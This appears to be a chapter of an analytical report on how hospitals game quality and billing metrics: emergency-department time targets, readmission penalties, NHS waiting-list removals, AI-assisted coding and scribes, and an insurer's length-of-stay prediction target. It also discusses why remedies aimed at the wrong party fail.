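Tenbensel's team believes that the very short stays made the target significantly easier to meet. The direct effect on the percentage was small, since leaving those visits out lowers Hospital 4's late-2012 score only from 97.8% to about 97.1%. The arrangement probably helped more by keeping patients from waiting in the department for a bed.

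The study explains the differences between hospitals in terms of motive, opportunity and means, a frame taken from criminal investigation. The opportunity was the same everywhere, because the staff who had to meet the limit also recorded when patients came and went, and nobody independent audited the times. Interviewees at all four hospitals described taking patients off the computer while they were still in the department, which one called "quite unsafe".

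The hospitals used the space they had for patients to game the measure, and that space grew over time. Hospitals 3 and 4 opened larger departments and more short-stay space in early 2011, and gaming rose at both afterwards. It rose more at Hospital 4, whose unit took all kinds of patients, than at Hospital 3, whose unit took only medical patients.

The hospitals differed most in motive. At Hospital 1, a new chief executive put intense pressure on emergency staff, who had few beds. The staff moved patients to ward corridors and a handful of observation beds, or recorded departures that hadn't happened. Hospital 4's managers paid little attention to the target at first, then made it a priority for the whole organisation. Its very short stays came from a strategic decision about which patients to count. At Hospital 3, managers applied less pressure and some clinicians objected to recording false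 times. Gaming stayed lower there, and the hospital missed the target.

Tenbensel and colleagues conclude that high levels of gaming resulted more from senior management's strategies than from frontline staff's motives. The study covers only four hospitals, and the explanation depends on interviews held for another purpose. But it explains why gaming was highest at two hospitals that were opposites in size, spending and starting performance, which differences in staff character would not. An audit of who entered the false times at Hospital 1 would have identified the emergency staff but not the chief executive.

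Gaming also increased as hospitals approached the target, although earlier research had suggested that the worst performers would game most. A likely reason is that recording false times and transferring patients at the last minute only work for patients who are about to exceed the limit. A hospital where nearly half of patients stay too long needs much bigger changes to meet the target.

Other research on the same target found clear benefits for patients, probably because they moved through the hospitals more smoothly. Those benefits came in the first 18 months, before gaming intensified. A board would have been right to welcome a rising score in 2010 and to question one in 2012.

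### Patients who return without being readmitted

American hospitals facing Medicare's readmission penalty could also choose where to treat returning patients. The penalty counts patients who return as inpatients within 30 days. A hospital can reduce that number by preparing patients better to go home. It can also treat a returning patient in the emergency department and send them home, or keep them "for observation", sometimes in an ordinary ward bed with the same nurses. Either may be good care for someone who doesn't need admission. But observation can cost the patient money, because Medicare normally pays for a nursing home only after three days as an inpatient, and observation days don't count.

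Counting observation stays as returns to hospital halves the apparent fall in readmissions, but it is less certain that hospitals used these stays to avoid the penalty. Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues (2016) reported in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* that readmissions for the penalised conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015. Observation stays rose over the same years, but the largest increases were not at the hospitals where readmissions fell most, which is evidence against simple substitution. Hospitals also had another reason to use observation, because Medicare's auditors were refusing to pay for short inpatient stays that they considered unnecessary.

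Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge*, counted every kind of return after about three million hospital stays from 2012 to 2015. For every 100 patients discharged, readmissions fell by 0.023 a month, while emergency visits that ended in discharge rose by 0.023 and observation stays by 0.022. Patients were coming back slightly more often, and hospitals were admitting fewer of them. This undermines the idea that patients were recovering better at home, though it doesn't establish a motive.

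The more serious worry is that hospitals turned away people who needed a bed. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (2018), an earlier study by Wadhera's group, covered about eight million stays. Deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster than their earlier trend for heart failure and pneumonia, both after the programme was announced and after penalties began, but not for heart attacks. Most of the increase was among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were refusing them. Yet deaths within 45 days of admission showed no significant increase beyond the earlier trend.

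Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) also examined deaths during and after hospital stays for the three conditions. They found that deaths in hospital were falling, while deaths after discharge had been rising for heart failure and pneumonia, with no change in trend that they could attribute to the programme. The disagreement is partly about when to start counting. If hospitals discharge dying patients earlier, for example to a hospice, deaths after discharge rise even if no more people die. Counting from admission avoids this problem and gives less support to the claim that the penalty killed people, but it can't exclude harm to a smaller group, such as patients sent home from the emergency department.

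### Lowering a mortality ratio through the records

In a documentation programme, specialist staff search the charts for conditions that doctors treated but didn't name, and ask the doctors to add them. The additions lower the mortality ratio by raising expected deaths, as in route (c), and the programme needs no new beds.

In a typical risk model, a diagnosis multiplies a patient's predicted odds of death. A diagnosis that doubles the odds raises a patient's predicted risk from 15% to 26%. If the programme adds such a diagnosis to 234 of the 1,000 patients at the sepsis hospital, expected deaths rise by about 26, enough to lower the hospital's ratio of observed to expected deaths from 1.00 to 0.85.

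A hospital could get the same increase in expected deaths with less work by reviewing only the charts of the 150 patients who died. Raising their average predicted risk from 15% to about 32% would add 26 expected deaths. Even if every new diagnosis were accurate, the ratio would still be misleading, because diagnoses missing from the survivors' charts would not be added.

Hospitals that would rather not change their records to raise their expected deaths have a reason to do so anyway. Suppose every other hospital raises its expected deaths in the same proportion, and statisticians then recalibrate the model so that expected deaths match actual deaths nationally. The other hospitals' ratios of actual to expected deaths would return to about 1.00. The ratio of a hospital that left its records alone would rise to about 1.17 with no change in its care.

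Before the current generation of AI, Pronovost (2016), in *Doctoring to the test*, described his hospital's work on measures of preventable harm such as blood clots and pressure ulcers. These are counts of injuries, not mortality ratios. The hospital assigned several full-time employees to the scores, and doctors, nurses and managers also spent some of their time on them. Measured harm fell by 40%, but well over 80% of the improvement came from documentation and coding. Hospitals in Maryland had up to 9% of their revenue at stake in quality payments, when the average hospital margin was under 3%.

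Much of that paperwork may have corrected real errors. For some of the measures, more than half of the recorded injuries turned out to be false when staff checked the charts. For example, a pressure ulcer that a patient already had on arrival could count against the hospital if nobody had noted it. The later figure was then probably more accurate than the earlier one, but the fall between them mostly didn't reflect fewer injuries. With any documentation programme, a board can misread the trend by assuming it is as reliable as the latest number. Pronovost's account is one insider's view of one hospital, so the 80% shouldn't be applied to others.

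AI lets hospitals do the same work with much less staff time. Software can search every chart for conditions the doctor has not named and prompt the doctor before the patient leaves, whereas a human team may have time only for selected cases. There is little direct evidence of how such tools affect mortality ratios, and an analysis of AI coding by American insurers concerns payment instead. The closest case so far is Lausanne, where sepsis coding rose during the programme. England's waiting lists provide better evidence of institutions using software to change a published score.

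### Shortening a waiting list by checking it

England's main waiting-time statistic counts pathways. A pathway runs from a patient's referral to the start of treatment or another decision that ends the wait, and one patient can be on several. The long-standing target is for 92% of pathways on the list to have lasted no more than 18 weeks, and the government set an interim target of 65% for March 2026.

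Hospitals also check their waiting lists for people who shouldn't be there, such as patients who have died, paid for private treatment or been entered twice. The National Health Service (NHS) calls this validation. Suppose a trust has 50,000 pathways on its list and 31,000 of them, or 62%, are within 18 weeks. If 2,300 of the longer waits come off the list, the share rises to 65%, whether surgeons treated those patients, the entries were duplicates or a clerk deleted them by mistake.

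In April 2025, The Guardian (2025) reported that trusts had to validate their entire lists and would be paid for each patient removed, without the previous cap of 5% of the list. *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), an opposition MP's record of ministers' answers published by the Office for Statistics Regulation, states that hospitals earned £33 for each "clock stop", the end of a recorded wait, above an agreed baseline. NHS England, which runs the service, paid out £32.5 million for validation in 2025–26. If the £33 rate applied to the whole sum, it paid for about 986,000 extra clock stops. Yet the health department told Parliament that it held no central count of pathways removed through validation.

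The public debate has therefore centred on a residual:

unreported removals = list at start + new pathways − completed pathways − list at end

Smyth (2026) reported in *NHS*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that 21.8 million pathways left the list in 2025–26. Hospitals reported 18.6 million of these as completed, and the other 3.18 million were unreported removals.

Watson and Fisher (2025), in the Nuffield Trust analysis *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, reported that hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals in May 2025, yet the list was shrinking. Unreported removals had averaged 244,578 a month over the previous two financial years. Watson and Fisher accept that validation is legitimate but object that outsiders can't see what the removals represent. They also describe a booking system that automatically drops some referrals after 180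 days without action. Nobody knows how many of those patients end up among the unreported removals, and a clinician may never have considered their cases.

NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) defends these removals, which are not new. They averaged 17% of all removals before the pandemic and 14% since 2021. Many result from late paperwork, because a hospital that discovers in June that a patient began treatment in March can correct the list but can't add the treatment to June's figures. Among unreported removals with a recorded reason, 49% were patients who had started treatment, almost the same as the 50% among completed pathways. At least 73% involved an outpatient visit or hospital stay. Parallel Parliament's *Health Services* reproduces the government's argument that accurate lists also reduce missed appointments and save clinicians' time. Official guidance requires hospitals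 to get a clinician's agreement before returning a patient to the referrer, and to write to the patient and the family doctor.

This is a good answer to the claim that all 3.18 million were patients struck off untreated, but it is less reassuring about the paid removals. The recorded reasons cover only 113,000 cases in 2025, a small and possibly unrepresentative fraction, and a hospital visit before removal doesn't prove that the patient got the treatment they were waiting for. The 50% figure also weakens a common official claim, made by a minister in the Commons, that more than 85% of removals resulted from patient care. A "completed" pathway can also end because the patient declined treatment, died or went back to a family doctor.

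Both sides can quote a share of the improvement that suits them. Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists* reports that the health department counted 55,000 more completed pathways a month than a year earlier, and 13,500 more removals through validation. The removals are about a fifth of the extra exits, which matches the headline of Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour*. But most of the extra treatment went to meet new referrals. Over a year, the extra removals would total 162,000 pathways, about half of the list's 312,000 fall in 2025–26. The periods don't match exactly, and it is unclear how the department counted validation removals when it had told Parliament that it didn't hold those figures centrally.

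In March 2026, the last month of the financial year, the share of waits within 18 weeks jumped by 2.7 percentage points to 65.3%, a spike resembling the one at New Zealand's six-hour limit. NHS England's *"Huge moment" as the health service hits 18-week target* (2026) credited a record year in which 506,000 more people started treatment or completed care. *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'*, in the NHS managers' trade journal HSJ, quoted experts who attributed most of March's improvement to a record number of unreported removals. HSJ also found that 21 trusts owed their whole year's improvement to March. Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS 'sprint'* (2026) reported that the waiting list grew again in April.

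Some of the effort in March went into caring for patients. The Health Foundation's *Progress* (2026) notes that hospitals often meet such deadlines by running extra evening and weekend clinics, which help the patients who attend even if staff can't keep up the pace. A jump in measured performance before a deadline, followed by a stall, could therefore reflect gaming, overtime or both.

AI now helps to check who should be on a waiting list. Healthcare Management's *Midlands trust uses AI to help reduce surgical waiting lists* describes a system at University Hospitals of North Midlands that read more than a million clinical documents in its first week. It identified almost 1,500 patients whom the trust could reportedly remove safely, and it also looks for patients who need follow-up. Digital Health's *Chelsea and Westminster pilots clinical letters tool on FDP* describes a simpler tool that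 picks out letters containing "discharge" or "discharged". Somebody has to read each letter, because those words might refer to a patient who has finished with one clinic but still needs an operation from another, or to a leaking wound. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits*, which covers related software on the same national platform, reports that clinicians make the final removal.

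The institution could game the list even if neither tool had a flaw. A hospital could apply an accurate program only to patients approaching 18 weeks, or act faster on its suggestions to remove patients than on those to follow them up. An honest hospital would check patients however long they had waited, and have clinicians with no stake in the target review a random sample of the removals.

The national figures can't yet settle the matter. In *NHS England's Referral to Treatment RTT* (2026), the Office for Statistics Regulation let the statistics keep their official accreditation but asked for more clarity about unreported removals. For summer and autumn 2026, NHS England planned a nine-week effort to improve the data, with an analysis of the reasons for removal. In a later letter, the regulator wrote that the figures still didn't clearly separate treated patients from those removed without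 treatment. The figures also don't record how many removed patients later had to rejoin the list.

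## When software, staff and management all play a part

At an American hospital, a program may suggest an extra diagnosis, a doctor or coder may accept it, and managers may have bought the program because it raises income. In 2026 insurers accused hospitals of using such software to make patients look sicker on their bills. The dispute is about payment, but a secondary diagnosis that raises a bill can also raise the expected number of deaths used in a quality score, as in route (c).

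### How one diagnosis raises a bill

American insurers usually pay hospitals a fixed price per admission. The price depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), which reflects the main diagnosis or operation and often has two or three levels of severity. A single secondary diagnosis from an official list of complications can move a patient up a level. According to RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, about 21% of all diagnosis codes are on that list in fiscal year 2026, including the code for anaemia after sudden blood loss.

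AI coding tools scan the notes and laboratory results for such diagnoses and propose them for billing. Many hospitals also use ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note, which gives the coding tools more text to search.

An added diagnosis can also affect a mortality ratio, depending on the condition. Anaemia in new mothers should hardly matter, because very few of them die, but sepsis matters a great deal. According to Roy and S K, the chief executive of the insurer Centene told investors that patients with a fever at some emergency departments "all of a sudden all have sepsis". If those patients had ordinary infections, the hospitals would have lower sepsis mortality and higher income, as in routes (a) and (b). However, Centene pays such bills, and its chief executive gave no figures with the remark.

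### The insurers' estimates

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association is a federation of insurers that together cover a third of Americans. In September 2026 it estimated that more complex coding had added $942 million to its members' costs between 2023 and 2025. *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the share of inpatient cases billed as medically complex rose from 37% to 40%, and that secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million, or about 70%, of the added cost. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), the association noted that software can easily find such diagnoses because they can rest on a single laboratory value. As an example, it said that hospitals recorded anaemia after major bowel surgery more often without giving more blood transfusions.

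An earlier study by the association's data company explains its method in more detail. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, used claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for plans with about 62 million members. They compared what the plans paid in the last year with what they would have paid if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its first-year level. In simplified form,

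added spending = admissions × (new complex share − old complex share) × extra price of a complex admission

If the complex share of 100,000 admissions rises from 50% to 54%, and a complex admission costs $5,000 more, spending rises by $20 million. Inpatient costs per member rose 9% from 2023 to 2024, and Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of that rise to coding. The association's press release on the study puts the totals at roughly $663 million for inpatients and at least $1.67 billion for outpatients. The inpatient figure covers some of the same period as the later $942 million, so the two shouldn't be added.

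This calculation removes the effect of rising prices but counts every increase in the complex share, so the total includes extra payments for patients who really were sicker or whose illnesses coders used to miss. The claim that AI was responsible rests on separate evidence, mainly the timing of the increase and the hospitals where it occurred.

Wennberg and colleagues found that a tenth of hospitals had a rise of 13.1 percentage points between the second quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2025, compared with 4.2 at the rest. Complex admissions are more common in winter, so comparing a spring with a winter exaggerates both figures. Averaging the quarterly results over each full year removes most of this problem.

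| Year (April to March) | Complex share, fastest-growing tenth | Complex share, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 48.7% | 52.3% |
| 2023–24 | 53.3% | 52.9% |
| 2024–25 | 57.4% | 53.6% |

The contrast between the groups becomes sharper, with a rise of 8.7 points against 1.3. But the rise at the fastest-growing hospitals didn't speed up, as it might have if spreading software were behind it. The share rose 4.6 points from the first year to the second and 4.1 from the second to the third, although Wennberg and colleagues treat the first year as a baseline before much AI use and the last as a time of heavier use. This is only weak evidence against the AI explanation, because hospitals adopted the tools at different times and nobody knows how fast the share would have grown without them.

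Selecting the hospitals with the largest increases also guarantees that the group's increase will be large. The study included hospitals with as few as 500 admissions over three years, or about 42 a quarter. At a hospital that small, chance alone could typically move the complex share by 11 points between two quarters. But chance is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because the group's share climbed fairly steadily over twelve quarters.

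### Anaemia after childbirth

The most detailed evidence concerns new mothers. Heavy bleeding during birth can leave a woman with too few red blood cells, and a hospital that codes this as acute posthaemorrhagic anaemia can receive a higher payment. Wennberg and colleagues divided hospitals into those where use of the code had grown by at least 30% and the rest.

| Share of maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
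|---|---|---|
| Anaemia code, high-growth hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Anaemia code, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, high-growth hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The high-growth hospitals began by coding anaemia at half the rate of the others, which suggests that they had been recording too little. If the others' 8.2% is about right, catching up would explain 4.2 of the 8.3 percentage points they added. The remaining 4.1 took them well above the other hospitals. Their transfusions rose by half, to roughly the same rate as at the others, but their use of the anaemia code tripled.

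*Payer study* (2026), from the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), gives the hospital finance profession's answer. Shawn Stack, HFMA's director of perspectives and analysis, objects that doctors treat many cases of this anaemia with iron or observation, so the absence of a transfusion doesn't make the diagnosis wrong. Stack is right. If hospitals had started recording more cases, whether genuine but mild or false, the anaemia code would have become more common while transfusions stayed level. The transfusion figures do count against the idea that these mothers were bleeding much more than before, but they can't show whether a hospital corrected its records or inflated them.

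One Blue Cross plan checked the charts at a single hospital system, where use of the anaemia code had risen from 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. The plan reviewed maternity cases with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% met established clinical criteria for the diagnosis. Kim (2026) repeated the result in *AI was supposed to cut health care costs* but called this the system with the steepest rise, whereas Wennberg and colleagues describe it only as one of the largest outliers.

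If the audited cases were typical and exactly 20% were valid, valid cases would make up 4.7% of the system's maternity admissions in 2024. If every case recorded in 2022 was also valid, better recording would account for only 1.8 of the 20.6 added points.

This is the strongest evidence of false diagnoses in the dispute, but it is narrow. The plan picked an outlier, and the published account gives neither the number of charts nor the criteria. The reviewer worked for the party that would save money if the diagnoses were rejected. A review by an obstetrician paid by neither side, who read charts from several hospitals without knowing which used AI, would be much better evidence.

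The added spending linked to this one diagnosis is also uncertain. Wennberg and colleagues put the added maternity spending at $22 million over their study period, but Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the same amount for one year. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee, a member of the federation, reports that its costs for a blood problem in new mothers rose by more than $2.6 million between 2021 and 2024, with little change in treatment.

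### Sicker patients, older omissions and rival interests

The main explanation in the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is that hospital patients really have become sicker, because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and doctors now treat many milder cases outside hospital. The association cites a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index is the average payment weight of a hospital's DRGs, so it can't show that the new codes are accurate, since it rises when hospitals record more complications, whether or not patients have them.

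The movement of milder cases to outpatient care is a better argument and could well explain the slow rise at most hospitals, but it doesn't explain the faster rise at a tenth of hospitals. Razia Hashmi, a vice president of the insurers' association, asked reporters why two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, Muoio (2026) quotes Hashmi as conceding "an element of correct coding" but considering technology-enabled upcoding more likely.

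Software vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation and blame the billing system, according to LaPointe (2026) in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. The claim about under-documentation is plausible, since coders do miss real illness, as the German sepsis charts showed. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University whom Bot Mutiny quotes, agrees that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate. He adds that others are accurate but raise the payment without changing the patient's care. An auditor who checked only whether each diagnosis was true would pass both kinds.

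The hospitals also point to the insurers' own record. Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, the alternative to government-run Medicare, receive more money for members with more recorded illness. The American Hospital Association cites MedPAC's 2025 report that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. It also mentions one insurer's March 2026 settlement with the Justice Department and a suit that Massachusetts filed against another in May. It complains that the same companies describe their members as sick when the government is paying them and as healthy when a hospital bills them. Some reduce payments automatically, without reading the records.

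This is a fair reason to distrust an insurer's estimate of what hospitals have gained from coding. It has no bearing on whether a particular mother had anaemia, and the hospitals have just as strong an interest in the opposite answer. They have also accepted that the software can hallucinate, meaning produce output with no basis in the record. In a March letter to the government, the American Hospital Association (2026) recommended that vendors test AI coding tools to reduce this risk.

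### AI note-taking and coding in clinics

Researchers with no direct stake in the dispute have studied ambient scribes more closely than hospital coding tools. Most of this work covers outpatient visits, which American doctors bill at one of several levels based on how complex the decisions were or how long the visit took.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,565 doctors at the University of California San Francisco, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe. Over about 1.2 million visits, it compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change among doctors who had not adopted one. Billing is measured in relative value units, the points that Medicare converts into dollars. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit. They also billed 1.81 more units per week, partly because they saw 0.8 more patients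 a week. Insurers refused their claims no more often than before.

At Medicare's 2025 rates, the weekly gain comes to $3,044 per doctor per year. Wennberg and colleagues cite a vendor that advertises $13,000 per clinician. Private insurers pay more than Medicare, which may explain some of the gap, but the vendor also has an incentive to publicise the customers with the largest gains. The San Francisco doctors chose when to start using a scribe, so adopters may have differed from the rest in ways the comparison didn't account for. Holmgren and colleagues say they can't tell whether the higher billing reflects more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

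Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* reports much larger changes at six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. From 2018 to 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. The analysis had no comparison group, and much of the period came before scribes were common. New billing rules in 2021 also changed how doctors choose a level.

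An earlier Trilliant analysis provides a rough check. In physician offices generally, the share of visits billed at the second-highest level for established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. That 6.5-point rise covers one year less than the figures for the six systems and only one of the two billing levels, so a good part of the six systems' increase was probably part of a wider trend. AI may have contributed the rest, but Trilliant's figures can't show that it did.

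Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite results published by hospitals and vendors. Recorded diagnoses at a Texas cancer practice rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with an ambient scribe, and a Virginia health system recorded 14% more of the diagnoses Medicare Advantage uses to set payments. Dai and colleagues caution that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions, so fuller notes aren't necessarily inflated. Fuller notes might even lead to earlier treatment, but none of the figures cited shows whether they did.

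Doctors themselves may value help with billing. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, a study of clinicians' discussions, found that many described the benefits of AI scribes as complete records, coding support and wording that satisfies payers. Several doubted that the tools let them see more patients.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a hospital's secondary diagnoses have risen since it bought AI coding software. Five explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. The first three in the table attribute the rise to the software, the clinicians and the management, respectively. Hospitals themselves offer the other two.

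| Explanation | Where extra diagnoses should appear | What else one should find |
|---|---|---|
| Software built to find billable conditions | Wherever a hospital switches it on, from that month | The same extra diagnoses when someone runs it on old charts |
| Clinicians accept prompts too readily | Mostly among the doctors who accept most prompts | Charts that don't support the accepted diagnoses |
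| Managers choose and configure it for revenue | At some hospitals with the product and not at others | A rise mainly in diagnoses that pay, and few deletions |
| Earlier records were incomplete | Where recording had been sparse, until it catches up | Supporting test results, and more diagnoses that don't pay |
| Patients are sicker | At hospitals with and without the software | Worse test results and more treatment |

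The insurers' figures fit several rows. Incomplete records would explain why the fastest-growing hospitals started low, but not why they rose past everyone else. The concentration in a tenth of hospitals could be due to the software or the managers, or to the clinicians if those hospitals trained their doctors to accept prompts.

It would help to know whether diagnoses that don't affect payment also rose. We can't tell from the insurers' 70% figure, because only diagnoses that raise payment can add to a total of extra payments.

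The vendors' advertising is some evidence of what managers knew. Wennberg and colleagues list customer stories that credit coding software with $5.3 million a year in new revenue at one hospital system and $11.3 million at another. One vendor advertises five dollars back for every dollar spent, with no change to how staff work. Managers who bought this software knew it was likely to raise income. They may also have believed, perhaps correctly, that the hospital had already earned the money and failed to bill for it.

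Trilliant Health argues that fraud is unlikely because the increase was similar across unrelated health systems, and fraud on that scale would need a conspiracy among vendors or doctors. But hospitals can change in the same way without conspiring. They may have bought programs with similar default settings, or their managers may each have responded to the same prices. The similarity is therefore a reason to doubt a conspiracy, but it doesn't rule out any of the first three explanations.

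Claims data can't show who is responsible. A claim lists the diagnosis and the price, but not the laboratory result behind the diagnosis or the sentence in the note that supports it. It also doesn't record whether a program proposed the code, who accepted it, or how many other suggestions that person rejected. DHInsights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026) points out that the March study doesn't identify which AI tools the hospitals used, or whether they used any.

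The insurers' association tried to fill this gap by looking at hospitals that had publicly announced their use of AI, or whose vendor had. At one of them, a measure of patient complexity rose 6.7% after the announcement, compared with 0.9% at other facilities in the same state. A single example chosen from many is weak evidence, since some hospital will always have risen faster than its neighbours. The association then found other hospitals across the country with the same pattern as the known adopters. Counting those hospitals as further evidence about AI would be circular, because the pattern is the only sign that they used it.

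The hospitals have much better data. Their record systems could show whether each diagnosis began as a prompt and what the doctor did next. If the doctor used an ambient scribe and the hospital keeps the recording of the visit, an auditor could also compare the note with it, as Dai and colleagues recommend.

### Shares that don't add up

Even with perfect records, a board might not be able to work out how much of the rise each party caused. Suppose a hospital pays doctors a bonus for thorough documentation and also introduces software that prompts them to consider a diagnosis. The table shows the share of patients who would receive the diagnosis under each arrangement.

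| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 4% | 5% |
| Prompts | 6% | 12% |

The prompts alone add 2 points and the bonus alone adds 1, but together they add 8. The other 5 points appear only when both are present, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

These numbers could arise quite simply. Let 3.6% of patients have an obvious case that any doctor records, and another 20% have a borderline laboratory value. Without prompts, a doctor notices 10% of the borderline values, and with prompts 60%. Without a bonus, the doctor records 20% of those noticed, and with a bonus 70%. The share of patients with the diagnosis is then

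share = 3.6% + 20% × (fraction noticed) × (fraction recorded)

Without prompts or a bonus, this gives 3.6% + 20% × 0.1 × 0.2 = 4%. With both, it gives 3.6% + 20% × 0.6 × 0.7 = 12%. The prompts change what the doctor notices and the bonus changes what the doctor does about it, so each increases the other's effect.

The test of cutting one link at a time counts some of the increase more than once. If the hospital switches off the prompts and keeps the bonus, the share falls from 12% to 5%, so the prompts seem responsible for 7 of the 8 added points. If it ends the bonus and keeps the prompts, the share falls to 6%, so the bonus seems responsible for 6. These add up to 13 points, and the doctors could also have prevented all 8 by declining to record borderline cases. A vendor's claim that the software adds only 2 points and a critic's claim that removing it would take away 7 are both true, because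 the first describes its effect without the bonus and the second its effect with the bonus.

Some rules force the shares to add up. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised one for dividing the gains from cooperation. It averages what each cause adds over every possible order of arrival. The prompts add 2 points if they come first and 7 if they come second, an average of 4.5. The bonus adds 1 point if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, an average of 3.5. These shares add up to 8 only because the rule splits the 5 joint points evenly, which nothing in the hospital's data requires.

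A hospital that introduces the prompts and the bonus in the same month will see only the 4% and the 12%. To find the other two numbers, it would have to give some departments only the prompts and others only the bonus. Claims data from many hospitals could also provide those numbers, but only if someone knew which hospitals had the prompts, the bonus, both or neither.

An interaction like this might also help explain why the published results differ. The university in San Francisco set no extra productivity requirements for doctors who used a scribe, and billing rose only slightly. The same kind of software could have a far larger effect at a hospital that rewards its staff for using it fully, so the average effect across all hospitals with AI could be a poor guide to the effect at any one of them. Nobody has tested this, and the San Francisco tools wrote clinic notes rather than searching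 inpatient charts for complications.

### A prediction that became a target

Insurers' use of AI has raised the same problem of divided responsibility. In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported on naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that managed rehabilitation care for people in Medicare Advantage plans. Its program, nH Predict, compared each patient with past patients to estimate how many days they would need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Ross and Herman reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later tightened this to 1%.

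On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across an employee's patients, the employee would have to balance anyone who recovered slowly with somebody who left early. Either way, the target left little room for facts unavailable to the program, such as whether a patient had anyone at home who could help them climb the stairs.

A model used like this can appear far more accurate than it is. Suppose it predicts 14 days for a group of patients who would do best with stays averaging 18. If staff end coverage on day 14 and most patients then leave, the recorded stays will closely match the prediction. Anyone who checked the model against those records would conclude that it worked well, and a new version trained on them would also predict 14 days for such patients. Managers turned the estimate into a target and the staff's decisions made it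 come true, so the model needn't have exploited anything.

Here too, each party's part depends on the others. Without the target, employees could have treated the 14 days as a rough guide and approved more time. Managers could still have pressed for short stays without the program, but they could not have held staff to a number for each patient. An employee who ignored the prediction could have protected some patients but would have risked missing the target.

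UnitedHealth replied that the program did not make coverage decisions. The company said the program was a guide to the help a patient might need, and that decisions followed Medicare's coverage rules and the terms of the patient's plan. This is compatible with what Ross and Herman reported, because a person can make every decision and still be under pressure to agree with the program.

The same month, patients' families filed a proposed class action in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that UnitedHealth had used the program in place of doctors' judgement. This suit is separate from the Massachusetts one that the hospitals cite. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claims go ahead, partly because the company had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

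## Why a remedy aimed at the wrong party fails

An insurer in UnitedHealth's position could try to stop nursing home coverage from ending too early by retraining the program, disciplining employees who followed its predictions too closely, or dropping the target that held them to those predictions. If the target is the cause, only dropping it will work. Retraining the program would just change the number employees have to meet. Disciplining employees while keeping the target would punish them whether or not they met it.

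### The argument from separate signals

The same problem can arise with any quality metric. The argument has three premises:

1. The model, the staff and the institution each respond to a different signal: a training score, a displayed score, and payment or ranking.
2. A remedy usually changes one of these signals, or blocks one way of responding to it.
3. The signals that nobody has changed go on having their effect.

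A remedy aimed at the wrong party will therefore leave the distortion in place or move it somewhere else. Pressure migration occurs when someone blocks one form of gaming and it reappears in another.

However, pressure can shift to another form of gaming only if that form is available and worth its cost. Suppose a good mortality ratio earns a hospital $500,000 a year, and the ratio counts only deaths in hospital. Achieving that ratio through a coding review costs $200,000. Paying for hospice places, so that more patients die elsewhere, costs $400,000, and preventing enough deaths to achieve the same ratio costs $900,000.

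If an auditor stops the coding review, the hospital will turn to the hospice places. If the auditor stops both, the gaming ends, but care doesn't improve, because real improvement costs more than the reward. The payer could also cut the reward to $300,000, which would make the hospice places unprofitable but not the coding review, so the payer would need to audit only the coding.

### Three mismatches

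Suppose the sepsis hospital gets a bonus when its observed-to-expected ratio is below 0.90, and its board responds to the suspicious 0.85 by retraining the model. Under route (c), retraining doesn't change the ratio, because the coding review produced it. Under route (a), retraining on physicians' labels removes the 250 mild cases and returns the ratio to 1.00. The hospital then loses its bonus, so its managers have a reason to buy the coding review and bring the ratio back to 0.85. The model is now accurate, but no more patients survive than before.

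Disciplining staff fails when the gaming starts with managers. If managers open a unit where the waiting-time clock stops, staff who send patients there are following the rules and have done nothing to be disciplined for. If staff are entering false times under pressure from above, as at one of the New Zealand hospitals, their replacements will face the same pressure. Discipline may also push staff towards methods that are harder to detect, such as moving a patient to a corridor instead of recording a false departure.

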